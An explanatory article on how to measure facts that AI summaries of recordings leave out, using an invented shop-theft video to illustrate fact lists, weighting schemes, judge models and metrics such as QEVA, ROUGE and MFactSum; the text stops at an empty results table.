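# Measuring what AI summaries of video and audio leave out

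## What it means for a summary to leave something out

AI systems now write summaries of recordings such as meetings, medical consultations, police encounters and online videos, and many people read the summary instead of the recording. The two main errors in these summaries are fabrications and omissions. A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is a statement that the recording does not support. An omission is a fact in the recording that the reader needed but the summary does not convey. A summary with no fabrications can still mislead, because the missing fact might have changed the reader's decision.

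A summary is meant to leave things out. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a reduction of a source text, by selection or generalisation, to what is important in it. Selection drops facts, and generalisation makes them less specific. Whether an omission is an error therefore depends on who is reading the summary and what they need it for, which is much of the reason omissions are hard to measure.

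### How a system summarises a recording

For a video, a typical system picks out still images at intervals (frame sampling), so that the model receives a limited number of pictures instead of the whole film. Speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript. The system then combines the two, for instance by pairing descriptions of the images with the words spoken at the same moment, and a language model writes the summary from the result.

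Many systems ignore the pictures. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of research on spoken material, found that the most common approach is still to transcribe the recording and then summarise the transcript. Leaving out the pictures matters less for podcasts and meetings, where the words carry most of the content, than for a sports broadcast, where the picture does. Even when a recording is all talk, the transcript usually lacks intonation and emphasis, and a wrongly transcribed word can end up in the summary.

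In the alternative design, one model takes in sound and picture directly. Google's Gemini models work this way. By default, they process one frame per second alongside the audio, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail at that rate. Google's documentation also describes an "agentic" mode, which was added on 1 September 2026 according to TechDevNotes' *Gemini Docs* (2026). In this mode, the model moves around the timeline and loads only the parts of the transcript, picture or sound that seem relevant to the request. Google recommends it for long recordings and reports that it cuts the data the model has to process by up to 88%. Part of the selection therefore happens before the model starts writing.

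A model that can process both the sound and the images in a video may still fail to connect them. *AVSCap* (2026) reports a test of 13 such models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on describing videos. All of them did worst at linking the sound to the images.

### The shop recording

In an invented example, a shop's security camera records 20 minutes of video with sound. A guard says that a man has stolen an item. Five seconds of the video show the man paying for it, but nobody mentions the payment. A system transcribes the speech, and a language model summarizes the transcript as "A guard accused a man of stealing an item."

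The sentence is accurate, but the shop's manager reads it, never opens the video, and bans the man from the shop. Seeing those five seconds would have stopped her. The payment is an omission because it is in the recording, she needed to know about it, and the summary does not convey it. It is also a silent omission, meaning that the reader gets no sign that anything is missing. A note that the summary covered only speech would have given her a reason to watch the video, even though it would not have told her about the payment.

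The language model made no mistake with the transcript it received, which did not mention the payment. Adding pictures might not have helped, since sixteen frames spread evenly over 20 minutes are 75 seconds apart. Leaving out the payment still counts as an omission, because the definition compares the summary with the recording rather than with the last model's input. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written notes of medical consultations, uses the transcript as its standard of truth. That is sensible for a conversation, but a study designed this way could not detect the omission of a payment that nobody spoke about.

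### Compression, fabrication and vagueness

The summary of the shop recording also leaves out the colour of the man's coat, the song on the radio and the other customers who came and went, none of which a manager needs. Omitting them is compression, which means removing what the reader does not need, or merging details into a shorter statement that still conveys what the reader needs.

Hospital records give an idea of how much a competent summary leaves out. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare each sentence in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, 2.9 million sentences in all, with the clinician's account of that stay in the discharge summary. The model found no related statement in the account for 63.5% of the sentences and an indirect connection for 30.5%, while only 5.9% appeared there directly. These were written records, not video or audio,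 and the shares are rough because the model's labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians. Even so, too much was left out to treat every missing sentence as a mistake.

Software that treats missing details as mistakes can give a low score to a summary that is consistent with its source. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model trained to rate how closely two texts agree in their facts. In one case, experts had given a summary of a football story 5 out of 5 for consistency with the article, but the trained model rated the similarity of the two texts at only 0.45. The model it was based on had rated it at 0.91. The summary had kept the main facts, but the article contained more details.

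Whether a missing detail is an omission or good compression depends on the reader. Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, an illusory goal, because the situation, the audience and the intended use decide what belongs in a summary. A consultant who wants to know how long the shop's customers queue doesn't need the accusation or the payment, so leaving both out of his summary is good compression. Sometimes the writer knows the reader and the use in advance, which Sparck Jones called a tied situation. But anyone may read a summary of a public video, for any reason, so a tester has to assume a reader before counting omissions.

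Lin and colleagues judge separately whether a piece of information belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. Only the first judgment depends on who is reading, so omission is not just a matter of taste. Deciding what belongs also takes expertise. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, contrasts transcription, which aims for fidelity to the spoken words, with the judgment needed to decide what a medical record can safely leave out.

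Leaving words out of a summary can create a false statement, so omission and fabrication can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the summary had read "A man stole an item." The recording supports only that a guard accused him of it, so dropping the few words about the accusation would produce a fabrication. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) likewise lists dropped hedging that turns a tentative claim into a definite one as a type of hallucination in summaries of financial texts. Fox and colleagues found the same problem in notes written by clinicians, where "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The lost doubt could also be counted as an omission, but it is cleaner to call it a fabrication because the faulty statement appears in the text and a checker can compare it with the source.

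Vagueness is harder to classify. A vague summary hints at a fact without conveying it, as in "The man spent some time at the till before the guard spoke." The sentence contains nothing false, but a reader could not learn from it that the man paid. Counts of fabrication don't include such sentences. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark built on summaries of novels, expressly lists broad descriptions of events and blurred identities as acceptable. Some counts of omission miss vagueness too. Lin and colleagues grade coverage as absent, indirect or direct. The indirect level covers source sentences that support a claim in the summary but add a value, a time or a method that the summary lacks. That level is useful for recording vagueness, but their detector flags only the absent level, so it misses facts that the summary only hints at.

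Under the definition of omission, a fact is missing if the reader can't learn it from the summary. The summary doesn't convey the payment, so the payment counts as missing. The hint is still worth noting separately, because a manager who wonders what the man was doing at the till may go back and check the recording.

### Accuracy and recall

A measure of a summary's accuracy means little without a measure of its completeness. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues make this point about video descriptions in their benchmark *ARGUS*, noting that a model can avoid every falsehood by producing no text.

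The usual measure of completeness is recall. A tester draws up a fact list, the list of separate facts drawn from a recording against which its summaries are scored, and then works out

recall = facts on the list that the summary conveys ÷ all facts on the list.

Some papers call recall "coverage". A blank page has no false statements, but its recall is zero. Recall doesn't account for how important each fact is. If the list for the shop recording held ten facts and a summary conveyed nine, its recall would be 0.9 whether the missing fact was the payment or the song on the radio. Testers therefore often single out critical facts or give them more weight. Longer summaries can also score higher because they have room for more facts. A text that repeated the whole fact list would score 1 without summarising anything, so a fair comparison needs summaries of roughly equal length.

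What counts as an omission also depends on what goes into the list. Rawal and colleagues have people write a detailed description of each video, then count anything in it that is missing from the model's description as an omission. This suits their task, since the model is supposed to describe everything. If the same rule were applied to a summary, it would count every detail left out for brevity as an error.

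### Why omissions are hard to notice

To check for a fabrication, one takes a statement in the summary and looks for support in the recording. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no span of text to inspect, and that a summary can have support for every line yet lack a decision, qualification, quantity or condition that the source's meaning depended on. To find omissions, a checker has to go through the whole source, decide which facts matter, and look for each of them in the summary. This work grows with the length of the recording, while the work of checking for fabrications grows with the length of the summary, which is short by design. For the shop, the summary is one sentence and the video is 20 minutes long.

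In experiments by Fox and colleagues, judge models, which are language models that check summaries, detected missing facts less reliably than added or altered content. The experiments tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of clinical notes, in which one note was sound and the other had a single planted error. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63% when it was a missing fact. Chance would give 50%. The judges did not use extended reasoning, as is common in cheap routine checks, so a more deliberate judge might do better.

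Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar disparity in a different task. Models reviewing lists of acceptable answers caught planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry because it is written down, but has to think of a missing answer unaided.

People may not share this weakness. In a study described in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as outright errors, a quarter to a third of the time for each. The study was small, and the messages were short enough for a physician to hold the whole exchange in mind. Still, it suggests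 that human reviewers miss most errors of both kinds, and it is a reason for caution about the claim that omissions are harder for everyone to spot.

Those physicians were at least reviewing the drafts. People who read a summary instead of the recording usually have nothing to check it against, and there is good evidence that they don't notice what is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. One group read an article with three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The others read only the neutral point and one side's arguments. They considered their information just as adequate as the full group did, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a scale of 100).

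Their decisions still differed sharply. Of those who saw everything, 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging and 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against. When some of them later read the missing half, support for merging in both groups returned to about the level among those who saw everything. The experimenters removed an entire side of an argument, a greater loss than one dropped fact, so the size of the swing is weak evidence about a typical summary. The partial readers' undiminished confidence is more relevant to someone like the shop manager, who had no reason to suspect that the video showed anything else.

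## Choosing the facts a summary must keep

To catch more omissions, Fox and colleagues recommend checking whether a summary includes each fact on a list, instead of asking what is missing. The result depends heavily on the list, because a missing fact isn't counted if nobody listed it, and a list full of trivia makes a good summary look poor.

### Building the list

What counts as an omission depends on what the reader needs, so the tester first writes down who the reader is and what she has to decide. For the shop recording, the reader is the manager, who has to decide whether to ban the man.

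The tester then goes through the whole recording and notes what the picture shows, what people say, and any other sounds, such as an alarm or a slammed door. Watching once with the sound off helps, because someone following a conversation can easily miss a silent event. Each entry needs a time and its source, so that the tester can later check whether the facts missing from the summary were mostly things that nobody said. Some facts need two sources. To record whether a man paid before a guard spoke, for example, the tester needs the picture for the payment and the sound for the speech.

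Each entry should be a single fact that a summary could include or omit independently of the others. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build such lists to check long answers written by language models. They have a model split compound statements into short independent ones while keeping the dates, quantities and names. Each entry should also keep any attribution or doubt. If an entry read "the man stole an item" instead of "the guard says that the man stole an item", the list would reward a summary that falsely presented the guard's claim as fact.

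The next step is to merge duplicates. Jafari and colleagues extract facts passage by passage, group those that are nearly identical and keep one from each group. Without this step, a fact that a speaker repeated four times would count four times. In a video, the same event can also be listed twice because it was both seen and heard. For example, if the camera shows a card payment and the microphone picks up the card reader's beep, that is one fact that a system had two chances to find. But merging can go too far. "The cashier says he paid" and "the guard says he didn't pay" concern the same event and share most of their words, yet a summary that keeps only one of them leaves out a conflicting claim.

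How finely to split the facts is partly arbitrary, but it affects the score. If one tester lists a payment as a single fact, and another lists walking to the till, handing over the money and taking the change as three separate facts, the second list gives the payment three times the weight. A reasonable rule is to split a statement only where the reader might need one part without the other.

At least two people should grade the list independently, and the tester should report how far they agreed before they discussed their differences. A plain percentage can flatter them. Suppose two graders each mark three of twelve facts as critical, and two of their choices are the same. They have given the same verdict on ten facts out of twelve, or 83%, but graders who each picked three facts at random would agree on 62.5% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

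κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here it comes to 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement between graders is informative only if they have the same reader in mind. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, to compare summaries written to answer the volunteers' own questions. Cachola and colleagues rejected agreement as a sign of quality because people with different backgrounds should be expected to disagree about the same summary. Graders of a fact list should therefore all use the same written description of the reader. If they still disagree, either the description needs more detail or the fact is borderline.

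### Grading importance

One way to choose the facts is to see which ones people keep in their own summaries. In the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people summarise the same source. Annotators match the passages that express the same fact, and weight each fact by the number of summaries that contain it. A fact that appears in four of five summaries, for example, has a weight of 4. The method is called a pyramid because usually only a few facts have the highest weight and many have the lowest. A new summary's score is the total weight of the facts it conveys, divided by the highest total possible for a summary with that number of facts.

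The method has the advantage that nobody needs to define importance. The weights come from what people chose to include when they had limited space, and no single person's summary becomes the standard.

But people leave things out too, and a fact that all five summarisers omitted never enters the pyramid, so no later summary can lose marks for omitting it. If the summarisers' oversights were independent and each had an even chance of missing the payment, all five would miss it only one time in 32. In practice their oversights are likely to be related. Five people working from the same transcript will all miss the payment, and five people watching the video may all focus on the guard. Adding more summarisers doesn't help if they all miss the same things, and a system that omits exactly what people usually omit will get an excellent score.

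Standards based on the output of AI systems have the same weakness. Jafari and colleagues criticise an earlier measure that set the number of facts an answer should contain at the median number produced by a group of language models. That standard depends on the behaviour of the models being tested. Taking the list of facts from the recording is safer, with human summaries used only as evidence about the weights. Even then, a fact that no human summary includes is worth checking again before it gets a weight of zero.

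Researchers who study search engines use a simpler scheme. In 2003 the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, began to score some answers by "nuggets", or pieces of information. An assessor listed the nuggets that an answer could contain and marked each one as vital or merely okay. Okay nuggets didn't count towards recall, but including one let an answer run longer before it lost marks. That suits summaries well, since a harmless extra detail can't make up for a missing vital fact but isn't penalised as padding. The drawback is that one assessor decides whether each nugget is vital, with no middle ground, and when a list has only two vital nuggets, losing one halves the recall. In 2006 Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman proposed having several assessors vote on each nugget and using the votes to set its weight.

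*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a similar division to test how AI assistants answer everyday questions. Each question has two or three critical items, which would change the decision or protect the user, and two or three optional ones, which are accurate but safe to drop. One language model wrote the items and another rated them without seeing their labels. Its ratings matched the labels for 752 of 818 critical items (92%) and 1,038 of 1,178 optional ones (88%). Blind rating is an easy way to catch careless labels, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Cahyono was the only person who reviewed the final questions, and isn't an expert in the subjects they cover.

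Jafari and colleagues replace the two classes with a scale. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question, and again for how central it is to the topic, which they call salience. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the two are combined:

importance = α × relevance + β × centrality.

The tester chooses α and β. Recall then becomes

weighted recall = total importance of the facts conveyed ÷ total importance of all facts on the list.

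The two ratings can differ for the facts that a test of omissions is meant to catch. In a recording that seems to be about a theft, a five-second payment might get 5 for relevance to the manager's question but only 2 for centrality. With α and β both at 0.5, its importance would be 0.625, lower than the 0.75 for a fact rated 4 on both. When the reader's question is known, there is a good case for giving centrality little or no weight.

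Jafari and colleagues found that models covered highly important facts better than they covered the full list. This is mildly reassuring, though a language model also rated the facts' importance. If models tend to select the same facts, they will do well on a test in which another model set the weights.

Persona Recall, one of the measures that Cachola and colleagues examine, is based instead on what a particular reader needs. A language model receives the source and a description of the reader's role, field, needs and question, then lists the information that reader would require. The score is the share of those requirements that the summary covers. Of these schemes, this one comes closest to the definition of an omission, because it takes the reader's needs into account. But it also depends on the model's idea of what, say, a shop manager needs. In one test, with the smaller of two judge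 models, the score fell when the experimenters added unrelated sentences to a summary. They counted this as a success, because they wanted scores to fall when a summary got worse. It looks more like a fault in a measure of recall, since adding sentences doesn't remove any information.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) also provides direct evidence against letting a language model judge importance alone. It collected 3,600 answers from six models to sixty clinical scenarios and scored harm from omissions separately from harm from errors. A standard judge model gave an omission score of zero to 81.5% of the answers that the study's own procedure had flagged as harmful. Some of the flags may be wrong, but the gap is large enough that people who know the field need to check at least a sample of the model's grades.

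### Removing a fact to see whether the decision changes

All of these schemes rely on an opinion, or on several opinions, about which facts are important. The decision-flip test replaces the opinion with an experiment. According to Cahyono, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Telling incomplete truths*, define a critical fact as one whose removal flips the decision of a reader model, meaning a language model that stands in for the reader. In symbols, if T is a text containing every fact on the list, a fact f is critical when

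decision(T without f) ≠ decision(T).

The payment in the shop recording is critical because a manager who reads a full account doesn't ban the man, but bans him if the same account leaves the payment out.

Hong Kong consumer law uses a similar idea. Under the rule quoted in the Consumer Council's *The 2nd Offence*, leaving out material information is misleading if it causes, or would probably cause, an ordinary consumer to make a different decision about a purchase or other deal. The rule also covers unclear or ambiguous information, so a vague hint wouldn't necessarily protect the trader. MASK-OFF, a benchmark that Rahman and Moeljono presented in 2026, tests whether language models omit material facts.

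The test is useful because it gives a result for each fact and other people can repeat it. However, the result depends on which decision is being considered. If the account left out the guard's accusation, the manager still wouldn't ban the man, because she wouldn't know that anything had happened. The accusation therefore isn't critical to the decision about a ban, although any sensible summary of the incident would include it. For this reason, a tester should try several decisions that the reader might face, such as whether to apologise to the man.

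Removing facts one at a time can also miss a critical fact when another fact supports the same decision. Suppose the camera also showed the man putting a receipt in his wallet. If an account left out only the payment or only the receipt, the other fact would keep the decision the same, so neither would count as critical. Yet leaving out both would get the man banned. To catch such pairs, the tester can start from a bare account and add facts, or remove related facts together.

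Another difficulty is that a nearly undecided reader may change her mind over a trivial omission, while a very confident reader won't change hers over a serious one. It is more informative to ask many readers, or run a model many times, and record how the share choosing each option changes. If removing a fact raised support for a ban from 10% to 45%, the majority decision would stay the same, but few people would call the fact unimportant.

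Reader models also draw on their own knowledge. Cahyono had one play the user and state a plan after reading each answer. The plans were harmful or uninformed in 20 to 23% of cases in every condition, including one in which two of the assistants had left at least one critical item out of most of their answers. Cahyono attributes this to capable readers filling the gaps with background knowledge, such as the fact that generators give off carbon monoxide. This should be less of a problem for recordings, since general knowledge wouldn't tell a reader that a particular man had paid. For general advice, though, a test that uses a reader model may class a warning as unnecessary when many human readers would have needed it.

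### Comparing what two readers conclude

A summary can leave people with a false belief even if they have nothing to decide. The interpretation-gap test compares what readers of the short and full versions believe. Gehlbach and colleagues ran roughly this test with human readers in their school-merger experiment. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to run it on thousands of news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they open an article.

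In this procedure, a model was first given only the preview and wrote down what seemed to have happened and what it implied. It then did the same for the full article and compared the two accounts. It labelled the preview misleading if the article substantially revised or overturned the first impression of what kind of event this was, what caused it, who was responsible or how serious it was. If the article only added detail, the preview passed. This is a practical way to separate omission from compression because it tests how the missing material affects the reader's understanding.

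GPT-4.1 labelled the previews, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them again independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. The models agreed on just over 84%. The finished benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. The researchers chose that balance, so it is not an estimate of how often news previews mislead.

One preview showed Turkish soldiers, with a headline that described them as standing guard in a square in Istanbul. The model interpreted them as keeping order, but the article was about a failed military coup, and their presence was part of it. Nothing in the headline was false, but a reader would have misunderstood which side the soldiers were on.

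Three human annotators checked the labels in the test set. Their judgments matched the model's 94% of the time, and they agreed with one another at 0.81 on a version of kappa for more than two people. Both figures probably make the method look better than it is, because the annotators saw the model's interpretations and verdict before giving their own, and the researchers had already removed the cases on which the two models disagreed. One annotator who disagreed about the Turkish preview had connected the soldiers with the coup from the start, and so wasn't misled. Even in this test, whether something is missing depends on what the reader already knows.

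Two experts defined five types of cause, and a language model assigned one to each of the 500 misleading previews in the test set. It attributed 323 to missing background or conditions. GPT-5 rewrote the headlines, adding at most three words. When it could rephrase freely, 78% of the previews stopped being misleading, compared with 54% when it had to stay close to the original wording. The same automated procedure judged the rewrites, so these figures share its weaknesses, but they suggest that lack of space was often not the main obstacle. In some of the other cases, the picture itself gave the false impression and no headline could correct it.

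Li and colleagues also gave the preview and the article to other models and asked whether the preview was misleading. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, caught 42% of the misleading previews, and a much larger model from the same family caught 76%. After training on explanations of the gap between the two readings, the small model caught 88%, but it also wrongly flagged 16% of the sound previews, up from 5%. Explanations mattered for repairs too. When told only that a headline was misleading, not why, models fixed 17% of cases.

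*The Missing Parts* (2025) applies related reasoning to political claims that are accurate but incomplete. Its software looks for evidence the speaker left out, infers what the claim is meant to imply, and estimates how much the omitted evidence would change that conclusion. Adding this step to existing fact-checking systems raised their F1 score for identifying half-true claims by up to 16 points. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

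The interpretation-gap test doesn't need a fact list, so it can expose a loss that the list's makers overlooked. It can also detect several small omissions that mislead only together. But a gap between two readings doesn't show which missing fact caused it. A tester can find that fact by putting facts back into the summary one at a time until the two readings agree, and then add it to the list.

### A fact list for the shop recording

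The shop example needs a few more invented details to fill a list. The reader is still the manager, who has to decide whether to ban the man.

| Fact | Where it is in the recording | Grade | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard says that the man has stolen an item | Speech | Critical | 5 |
| The man pays for the item | Picture | Critical | 5 |
| He pays before the guard accuses him | Picture and speech together | Critical | 5 |
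| The man puts the item in his coat pocket | Picture | Important | 2 |
| The door alarm sounds as he reaches the exit | Picture and other sound | Important | 2 |
| The guard has his back to the till until the alarm sounds | Picture and other sound | Important | 2 |
| The guard takes the item from the man | Picture | Important | 2 |
| The man's coat is green | Picture | Optional | 1 |
| The man spends several minutes choosing | Picture | Optional | 1 |
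| Other customers come and go | Picture | Optional | 1 |
| Four people queue at the till | Picture | Optional | 1 |
| A song plays on the radio | Other sound | Optional | 1 |

The total weight is 3 × 5 + 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 28. Leaving out an optional fact is compression, not an omission. Optional facts have a weight of 1 only to give a fuller summary a little credit. A stricter tester could follow the nugget scheme and give optional facts no weight in recall.

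The payment is critical under both experimental tests. Without it, the manager bans the man and believes he is a thief, when he is a customer the guard wrongly accused. The order of events is also critical. "A guard accused a man of stealing an item, and the man paid for it" includes the payment but suggests that he paid because the guard had caught him. The summary also needs the accusation, because without it the manager wouldn't know what the incident was about.

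Other grades are open to argument. The guard's position explains his mistake, which is useful background for a decision about the man but could be critical for a decision about the guard. The consultant who studies queues would put the four people at the till first and leave out the accusation. A written description of the reader settles such cases, but not whether a critical fact should weigh 5, 10 or some other number.

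The choice of weights can change which summary scores higher. Suppose a long summary conveys everything except the payment and its timing. It reports that the man pocketed the item, that the alarm sounded and that the guard accused him and took the item back. Every statement is true, but the manager would be even more certain that the man was a thief. This summary scores 18 out of 28, or 0.64. A short summary reads "A guard accused a man of stealing an item that he had already paid for." It conveys only the three critical facts and scores 15 out of 28, or 0.54. For the short summary to score higher, each critical fact would have to weigh more than 6.5, and adding minor facts to the list would raise that threshold. Weighted recall should therefore be accompanied by a separate count of lost critical facts.

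## Scoring a summary against the fact list

The tester judges whether the summary conveys each fact on the list, then combines those judgments into a score. The calculation is simple, and most of the error comes from the judgments, particularly when a model makes them.

### From verdicts to a score

For a single summary, the tester can calculate plain recall, which counts every fact equally, weighted recall, which uses the weights on the list, and

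critical recall = critical facts conveyed ÷ all critical facts on the list

Suppose a summary of the shop recording conveys everything on the list except the song on the radio and the fact that the man paid before the guard accused him. Its plain recall is 10/12, or 83%. Its weighted recall is 22/28, or 79%, and its critical recall is 2/3, or 67%.

For a whole set of summaries, the most useful figure is often

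critical miss rate = summaries that drop at least one critical fact ÷ all summaries.

A system that conveys most critical facts can still produce many summaries that omit one. If it conveys each critical fact with probability r, and the losses are independent, a summary of a recording with k critical facts omits at least one with probability 1 − rᵏ. With 95% recall and ten critical facts, about 40% of summaries omit at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reducing that share to 5% would require a recall of about 99.5% per fact.

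Real losses usually aren't independent. A summary that omits the payment also omits the fact that the payment came first, and a system that works from a transcript tends to lose all the silent events together. At the same 95% recall, the miss rate would be only 5% if all the losses fell in the same summaries, and 50% if no summary lost more than one fact. Average recall therefore doesn't determine how many summaries have a critical omission, so the tester has to count them.

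An average score can also hide the loss of a single fact. Fox and colleagues had software check about 38 facts in each clinical note. Sound notes conveyed 95.3% of their facts on average and notes with an omission conveyed 92.9%, which leaves little room for a threshold between them. When set to wrongly flag only one of 47 sound notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes. A rule that used the same verdicts but flagged any note lacking a critical fact caught 20.6%, also with one false alarm. Fox and colleagues devised this rule after seeing the results, but it caught 27.8% of the 162 flawed notes they hadn't used to devise it.

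### Asking a judge model about each fact

The most direct method is to give a judge model the summary and one fact from the list, and ask whether the summary entails the fact, meaning that the fact must be true if the summary is. The judge answers yes or no, preferably quoting the words it relied on, and the tester repeats this for every fact. The judge shouldn't see the recording or its transcript, since it might then credit the summary with facts that appear only there.

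Asking a judge for a separate verdict on each fact helps more than just giving it the fact list. When Fox and colleagues asked a judge for one overall score, it ranked the note with the omission below the sound one in 57% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Adding a fact list to the instructions while still asking for one score raised this to 63%. Requiring a verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. More reasoning time also helped the judge that gave one score, but it reached only 70% even with the list.

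People agree well on whether a summary contains a given fact. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators who matched key facts to summary sentences reached a kappa of 0.86, although software had highlighted the most likely matches for them. Models' judgments can also come close to experts'. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared the combined verdict of ten judge models with the majority view of seven physicians on whether clinical summaries contained given facts. Kappa was 0.81 for summaries from one system and 0.75 for those from another. A single physician reached 0.67 on the first system's summaries.

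Judges do much worse when they rate completeness as a whole. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that judge models separated complete from incomplete medical answers with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. The range excludes some judges whose method resembled the one that had produced the labels.

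This procedure still misses facts that nobody listed, and the judge may give credit for a vague hint unless the instructions rule that out. A fact can also be present but hard to find. When Fox and colleagues deleted a fact from its main place in a note but left a restatement elsewhere, their critical-fact rule flagged none of the 57 notes. That result is correct under the definition of omission used here, but the restatement was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

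Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary conveys a fact, without asking a judge. They change the fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and leave the summary as it is. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is under each version of the source. The change should make the wording much less probable if the summary conveys the fact, and make little difference if the summary omits it.

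The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one summary that included a given fact and one that left it out. Averaged over up to three changes per fact, the method reached AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 with four different models. The best method that looked for the fact in the summary's text reached 0.64, but those methods used fairly small models, so the result doesn't show that this method would beat a strong judge. Changing unrelated facts gave results near chance, which suggests that the method responds to the right fact. However, the summary's probability also shifted when the source was only reworded. In a version that used one change per fact, subtracting this effect lowered the AUCs from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62.

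### Asking questions that the summary must answer

Another procedure treats the summary as a substitute for the recording and tests what someone could learn from it. Jung and Kim (2026), in *QEVA*, apply this to video. A model watches the whole video and writes ten questions about its main events, causes and themes. Another model tries to answer each question without seeing the video. If it succeeds, the question is too easy and drops out. A question also drops out if the model fails even with the video, since it may be ambiguous. A language model then answers the remaining questions using only the summary, and

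coverage = questions answered correctly ÷ questions kept.

QEVA also has a factuality score, based on questions written from the summary and answered from the video instead of the other way around. Its chronology score uses questions about the order of events. The overall score is the mean of all three.

To test QEVA, Jung and Kim collected 800 summaries by four models of 200 videos, each about 15 minutes long. Twenty students rated the summaries, with two students rating each one. QEVA's agreement with the ratings was 0.65 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how two methods rank each pair of summaries. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.65 means the rankings agree on roughly 82% of pairs. For coverage alone, tau was 0.60. When a model was given the video and the students' instructions and rated each summary directly, its overall tau was 0.54.

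Some of that agreement comes from telling strong models from weak ones. Among summaries by a single model, QEVA's tau was between 0.43 and 0.45 for three of the models and 0.15 for the fourth, Video-LLaVA, whose summaries were short and poor. QEVA is therefore more reliable for comparing systems overall than for judging which of two summaries from the same system left something out.

QEVA would probably also miss the shop payment. Its instructions forbid superficial factual questions and call for questions that a good summary could answer without detailed visual cues. A likely question is "Why did the guard stop the man?", which a summary that mentions only the accusation would answer. If the video models don't detect the five-second payment, the one that writes questions won't produce one about it. Even if such a question came from another source, the model that answers questions would fail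 to answer it, and the filter would discard it as ambiguous.

A tester can avoid this by writing the questions from the fact list. The wording should not give away the facts being tested. "How did the man pay?" reveals that he paid, so "What, if anything, did the man do at the till?" is a better question. Yes-or-no questions let a model score 50% by guessing, so the model should also be allowed to answer that the summary doesn't include the information.

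### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic procedure compares the summary's words with those of a reference summary written by a person. The best-known version is ROUGE, a family of measures introduced in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The recall form of ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference summary's words that also appear in the summary being tested.

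The shop recording shows why scoring by shared words fails. Suppose the reference is "A guard accused a man of stealing an item that he had already paid for." Changing "already" to "not" reverses the critical fact, but the new sentence still scores 93% because it shares 14 of the reference's 15 words. "The customer bought the goods before security wrongly called him a thief" conveys the critical facts but scores 7% because it shares only the word "a".

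In Jung and Kim's test, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.11 with the students' ratings, and BLEU-1, a similar measure based on single words, had a tau of 0.02. Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) found a closer relationship in *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, where summaries that omitted more had lower ROUGE-1 scores, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.57 across five sets of dialogues. But they also labeled omissions by comparing words with the reference summary, so some of the correlation came from the overlap in method.

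Word overlap also shares the weakness of other standards based on human summaries, which may themselves leave out important facts. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* found that human-written reference summaries scored well below summaries by leading language models.

Pennec, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Video and Text*, found a related problem when they had Gemini 1.5 Pro summarise soap opera episodes in two ways. One used a screenplay, made by adding descriptions of selected clips to the transcript, and the other used the full video and transcript. The screenplay summaries were shorter and conveyed more facts from both the picture and the dialogue, but they had a lower ROUGE-1 score (40.2 against 46.7).

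### Scoring picture and speech separately

Plain recall can also hide the loss of visual facts. In the soap opera summaries that Pennec and colleagues used as references, only about 14.5% of the facts came from the picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro's plain recall was 39.5% with the transcript alone and 40.9% with the video added, so by this measure the video seems to add almost nothing.

Their measure, MFactSum, separates the two sources. A language model splits the reference summary into facts and classifies each as visual or textual, with textual meaning that it comes from the dialogue. A fact counts as visual only if the transcript doesn't support it and a separate check, based on labelled examples, also classifies it as visual. A model then checks which facts the summary conveys, and

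MFactSum = (visual recall + textual recall) ÷ 2.

| Input to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Visual recall | Textual recall | MFactSum | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
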